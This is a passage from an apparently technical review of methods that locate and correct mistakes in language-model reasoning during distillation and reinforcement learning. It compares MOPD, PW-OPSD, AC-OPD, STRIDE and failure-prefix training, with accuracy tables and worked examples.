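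When this predictor chose the cut and the model received the instruction "Resolve this concisely." as a new user message, accuracy averaged 55.3% over four models and six benchmarks, compared with 37.1% for ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts. Learned cuts also did better than random ones. However, they mark where a restart works best, which may be some distance from the mistake. The instruction to be concise probably helped answers finish within the limit. Inserting "wait" into the model's own text at the same points helped little, which is more evidence that the word alone doesn't produce a correction.

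### Comparing answers to the same question

Reinforcement learning already samples several answers per question, and comparing them can help locate a mistake with almost no extra computation. If the two right answers to the shirt problem divide 40 by 0.80 and the six wrong ones take 20% of 40, the difference shows the mistake. In long answers, the wording diverges within a few tokens for harmless reasons, so the comparison has to consider what the answers mean, not just align their text.

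*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the comparison to the teacher. Its method, MOPD, puts two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question in the teacher's prompt, labeled as such. The teacher then scores a different answer by the student. In the main experiments, the teacher is a copy of the student, as in other forms of self-distillation.

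The choice of examples matters a great deal. The table shows the percent accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter student after training. Before training, the student scored 43.0% on chemistry and 31.0% on code.

| Answers in the teacher's prompt | Chemistry | Code |
|---|---|---|
| One right | 51.9 | 49.5 |
| Two right | 52.6 | 55.6 |
| One wrong | 35.7 | 46.7 |
| One right, one wrong | 60.5 | 58.9 |
| Two right, one wrong | 74.3 | 61.8 |

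A wrong answer helps when paired with a right one, but a wrong answer alone left the student worse at chemistry than before. Hübotter and colleagues likewise found that showing the teacher the student's failed attempt pulled the teacher toward the same errors. The useful information seems to come from the contrast between the right and wrong answers.

MOPD also beat SDPO, an earlier self-distillation method, by 12.3 points on code and 11.4 on chemistry. The chemistry result may overstate MOPD's advantage, because SDPO scored only 62.9% in this comparison, while Hübotter and colleagues reported 80.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions. On AIME 2025, MOPD scored 25.4%, slightly below GRPO's 25.8%. With a separate 14-billion-parameter teacher, the extra answers added 6.8 points on tool use but only 1.0 on code. The extra answers lengthened each training step by 9% on code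 and 33% on chemistry.

It is less certain whether the teacher locates mistakes better. Yu, Li and colleagues measured how often the teacher gave the better of two code answers a higher average probability. The rate rose from 0.13 without examples to above 0.32 when the prompt included right answers, and to 0.40 when it also included a wrong one. These figures aren't comparable with the usual 0.5 for guessing, because 57% of the questions had no right answer among the samples, which lowered the averages. They also concern whole answers, and nobody checked whether the new penalties fell on the step where the wrong answer first went wrong.

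### Stopping early or weighting later tokens

Several methods use the teacher's probabilities or a token's position to guess which part of an answer is worth training on, without looking for evidence of a mistake.

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, stop the feedback when the teacher no longer distinguishes clearly between the student's options. At each position they take the student's four most likely tokens and compare the teacher's two favorites among them, $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$:

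$$M_t = \log \pi_T(a^{(1)} \mid c_t) - \log \pi_T(a^{(2)} \mid c_t).$$

The software averages this margin over each sentence and tests whether the averages contain one downward step. It accepts a step if the step reduces the squared error by enough to justify two extra parameters. In an answer of $n$ sentences, the remaining error must be below $n^{-2/n}$ times the original, so with 50 sentences the step has to explain about 15% of the variation. The student then trains only on the text before the step, with weights increased to keep the answer's total weight unchanged.

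The rule found a clear step in 79% of answers, and the median cut came 13% of the way through. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the rule raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student on five math benchmarks.

| Text the student trains on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Whole answer | 36.8% |
| Up to a cut taken from another answer | 38.0% |
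| First 4,096 tokens | 39.4% |
| Up to the answer's own cut | 40.1% |

Cutting answers at positions taken from other answers still improved on ordinary OPD by 1.2 points, so more than a third of the full method's gain came from cutting answers at all, regardless of where. A fixed limit came within 0.7 points of the full method. Larger students gained 2.1 to 2.3 points.

The margin measures the teacher's confidence, so relying on it can mislead in the same way as rewarding confidence. For the three invented teachers in the shirt problem, the margin is 3.47 for the one that endorses the mistake, 0.77 for the one that corrects it by preferring "wait", and 0.03 for the uncertain one. Stopping feedback when the margin falls would rightly exclude the uncertain teacher, but it might also exclude the correcting teacher, while the endorsing teacher would continue to reward the wrong conclusion.

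PW-OPSD does almost the reverse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, give later tokens more weight. If $r$ is a token's position as a fraction of the answer's length and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, its weight is

$$w(r) = 0.25 + 0.75\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{r-0.30}{0.10}\right).$$

The first tokens get a weight of about 0.29, tokens halfway through get 0.91, and the last ones get almost 1.

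The schedule comes from an experiment that did use evidence of correctness. The researchers took right answers by a 4-billion-parameter model and found points where the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, was unsure of the next token. They inserted the teacher's preferred alternatives and had the student finish each answer without the solution. The student still reached the right answer at 271 of these points and usually failed to at 8, which were mostly early in the answer. Position separated the two groups with a score of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. No measure of the teacher's uncertainty scored above 0.57. With only 8 failures, however, the 95% interval for position is wide, from 0.66 to 0.95.

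PW-OPSD scored 1.0 point higher than uniform weights on AIME 2024 and 1.1 higher on AIME 2025, but 0.6 lower on HMMT 2025. Averaged over four benchmarks, the gains for three different models were 0.4 to 0.5 points.

These opposite rules can both help because they were tested on different sets of answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied only right answers, where most chances for a mistake have passed by the time the late text is written. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* applies to all of a weak student's answers, many of which contain a mistake by that point. Position is therefore a poor guide to which text to train on unless the answer's correctness is known. OG-OPSD fits both findings, since it trains on right answers in full and cuts only wrong ones.

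### Short continuations by the teacher

A location is more useful if the student also learns what it should have written there. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, provide this with a method called AC-OPD:

1. The student writes an answer and the teacher scores it as usual.
2. The software picks the eight tokens with the largest squared scores, $s_t^2$.
3. Just before each of those tokens, the teacher starts its own continuation of up to 16 tokens.
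4. The student imitates the opening part of each continuation, in addition to ordinary OPD on its own answer.

Making that opening part longer reduces noise in the target, because the teacher becomes more certain as it follows its own text, but it also moves the text away from anything the student would write. The software estimates both effects for each continuation and keeps 5.7 tokens on average. In tests on code with fixed lengths, eight tokens worked best and sixteen did worse.

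AC-OPD raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on code from 57.7% to 61.2%. On math, the share of problems the student solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 33.7% to 38.0%. For a 4-billion-parameter student, the gains were 1.1 points on code and 2.6 on math. Random positions gave only 58.6% on code, so most of the benefit on code came from the choice of position.

This approach works well for mistakes the teacher detects. If the teacher gives "20% of 40" a score of −2.30, the squared score is 5.29, which will probably rank high enough for the teacher to replace the step with the correct one. The student then learns a step it might never have sampled. But if the score is −0.04, its square is only 0.0016. The conclusion "so it cost 48", with a score of +0.12, would then rank above the mistake that caused it, and neither would be in the top eight in a long answer.

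### Restarting agents near a wrong action

Mistakes are easier to locate in the work of agents, which proceeds in turns that each end in an action such as a tool call. If a benchmark specifies the right actions, the first wrong turn is the first departure from them. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (Gui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to examine 267 failed retail tasks. It compared the teacher's average log-probability before and after the first wrong action, adjusting for the turn number. The log-probability was steady before the wrong action, fell when it occurred, and stayed low afterwards.

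This is some of the most direct evidence that a teacher's probabilities change when a mistake happens. The difference was modest, though, at 0.30 standard deviations. If both sets of turns follow normal distributions, a random turn from before the mistake would score higher than a random later one only 58% of the time. Later turns therefore score lower on average, but the difference is too small to reliably detect the mistake in any single task.

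STRIDE saves compute by stopping a run when the teacher's average log-probability for each turn, summed over the turns, falls below a threshold. It then finds the lowest-rated turn in the unbroken series of opening turns that the teacher rated above a second threshold, and starts the next attempt there. As the student improves at early turns, the restart point moves later.

| Training on retail tasks, 4B student | Success rate | Speed |
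|---|---|---|
| Full OPD | 47.7% | 1.0× |
| Early stopping only | 45.1% | 2.9× |
| Early stopping and restarts | 48.3% | 2.3× |

The 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 46.1%. In a larger test with two teachers and an 8-billion-parameter student, STRIDE scored 67.3% on retail tasks and 94.1% on telecom tasks, compared with 62.5% and 88.2% for full OPD. STRIDE was also three times as fast.

The stopping rule is less tied to mistakes than the analysis suggests. Log-probabilities are negative, so the sum falls with every turn, right or wrong. The teacher's average was roughly −0.7 per token, so a threshold of −2 would stop a typical run at the third turn even if the student had made no mistakes, while the tasks averaged almost 13 turns. Gui and colleagues note that the number of turns a run can cover is roughly fixed. The rule therefore works in large part as a length limit, and the restarts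 make up for the later turns it removes.

STRIDE treats a turn as "correct" if the teacher rates it highly enough, without checking the action itself. When the researchers stopped filtering turns this way, new attempts began from mistaken states and stopped almost at once, and performance collapsed. But a wrong action that the teacher rates highly would still pass the filter, and the student could then repeatedly start new attempts from the same flawed prefix.

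### Training from failed prefixes

Training can also start from flawed prefixes on purpose. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues wanted to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions it almost always answered correctly, which give GRPO nearly no training signal. They took 2,147 questions that the model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts and kept one wrong answer to each. They cut each wrong answer at a point where about half of new continuations reached the right answer, and trained the model with a variant of GRPO to continue from there.

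The target success rate is one half because the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. The standard deviation is 0.22 for a question the model solves 95% of the time and reaches its maximum of 0.50 for one it solves half the time. This is reinforcement learning rather than distillation, because there is no teacher.

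Average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same questions without the prefixes gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, harder questions gave 44.0%. Cutting every wrong answer at its midpoint, with no estimate of prefix value, gave 44.3%. Locating the mistake exactly therefore hardly matters for teaching recovery, and developers can skip most of the compute-heavy sampling.

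The researchers also measured recovery itself, using 131 questions that every model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, when a model had to continue from the first 30% of one of its own answers.

| Model | Opening of a wrong answer | Opening of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −12.0 | +20.0 |
| Trained on harder questions | −16.9 | +19.1 |
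| Trained from failed prefixes | −6.5 | +12.1 |

The trained model recovered from bad openings more often but made less use of good ones, perhaps because it had learned to treat the preceding text as unreliable. In Qiu and Agarwal's pilot, by contrast, students that imitated verified corrections became worse at recovering. The model here generated its own corrections and learned from whether they worked.

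The flawed prefix is part of the prompt, so this training doesn't directly make the mistake less likely. In the earlier table of accuracies, it would raise the repair rate $r$ and leave the mistake rate $m$ unchanged. With $m$ at 0.40, raising $r$ from 0.25 to 0.40 would increase overall accuracy from 64% to 70%.

### Mistakes the teacher shares

These methods differ most when the teacher would make the same mistake as the student. The teacher's probabilities then don't reveal the mistake, and only outside evidence of correctness can help locate it.

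| Method | What guides it | If the teacher shares the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | judgments of each step | finds it unless the PRM shares it too |
| New endings by the student | checked final answers | finds it if the student sometimes avoids it |
| MOPD | right and wrong answers in the prompt | may find it if one answer is right |
| Failure-prefix conditioning | checked final answers | teaches recovery without locating it |
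| PW-OPSD | position | finds it only if the solution in the prompt exposes it |
| *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* | the teacher's confidence | misses it |
| AC-OPD | disagreement with the teacher | misses it |
| STRIDE | the teacher's log-probability | misses it and may restart from it |

A habitual mistake is hard to detect even with new endings. The earlier wrong turn, for example, lowered the student's prefix value only from 0.125 to 0.05, and detecting that drop four times out of five would take about 220 endings at each cut. The right turn raises the value from 0.125 to 0.80, which eight endings would usually reveal. For habitual mistakes, searching the occasional right answer for a sharp rise may therefore take far fewer endings than searching the wrong answers for a drop. This student would produce at least one right answer in about 66% of groups of eight. In the other groups, the correct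 step has to come from a reference solution, a different model or a person.
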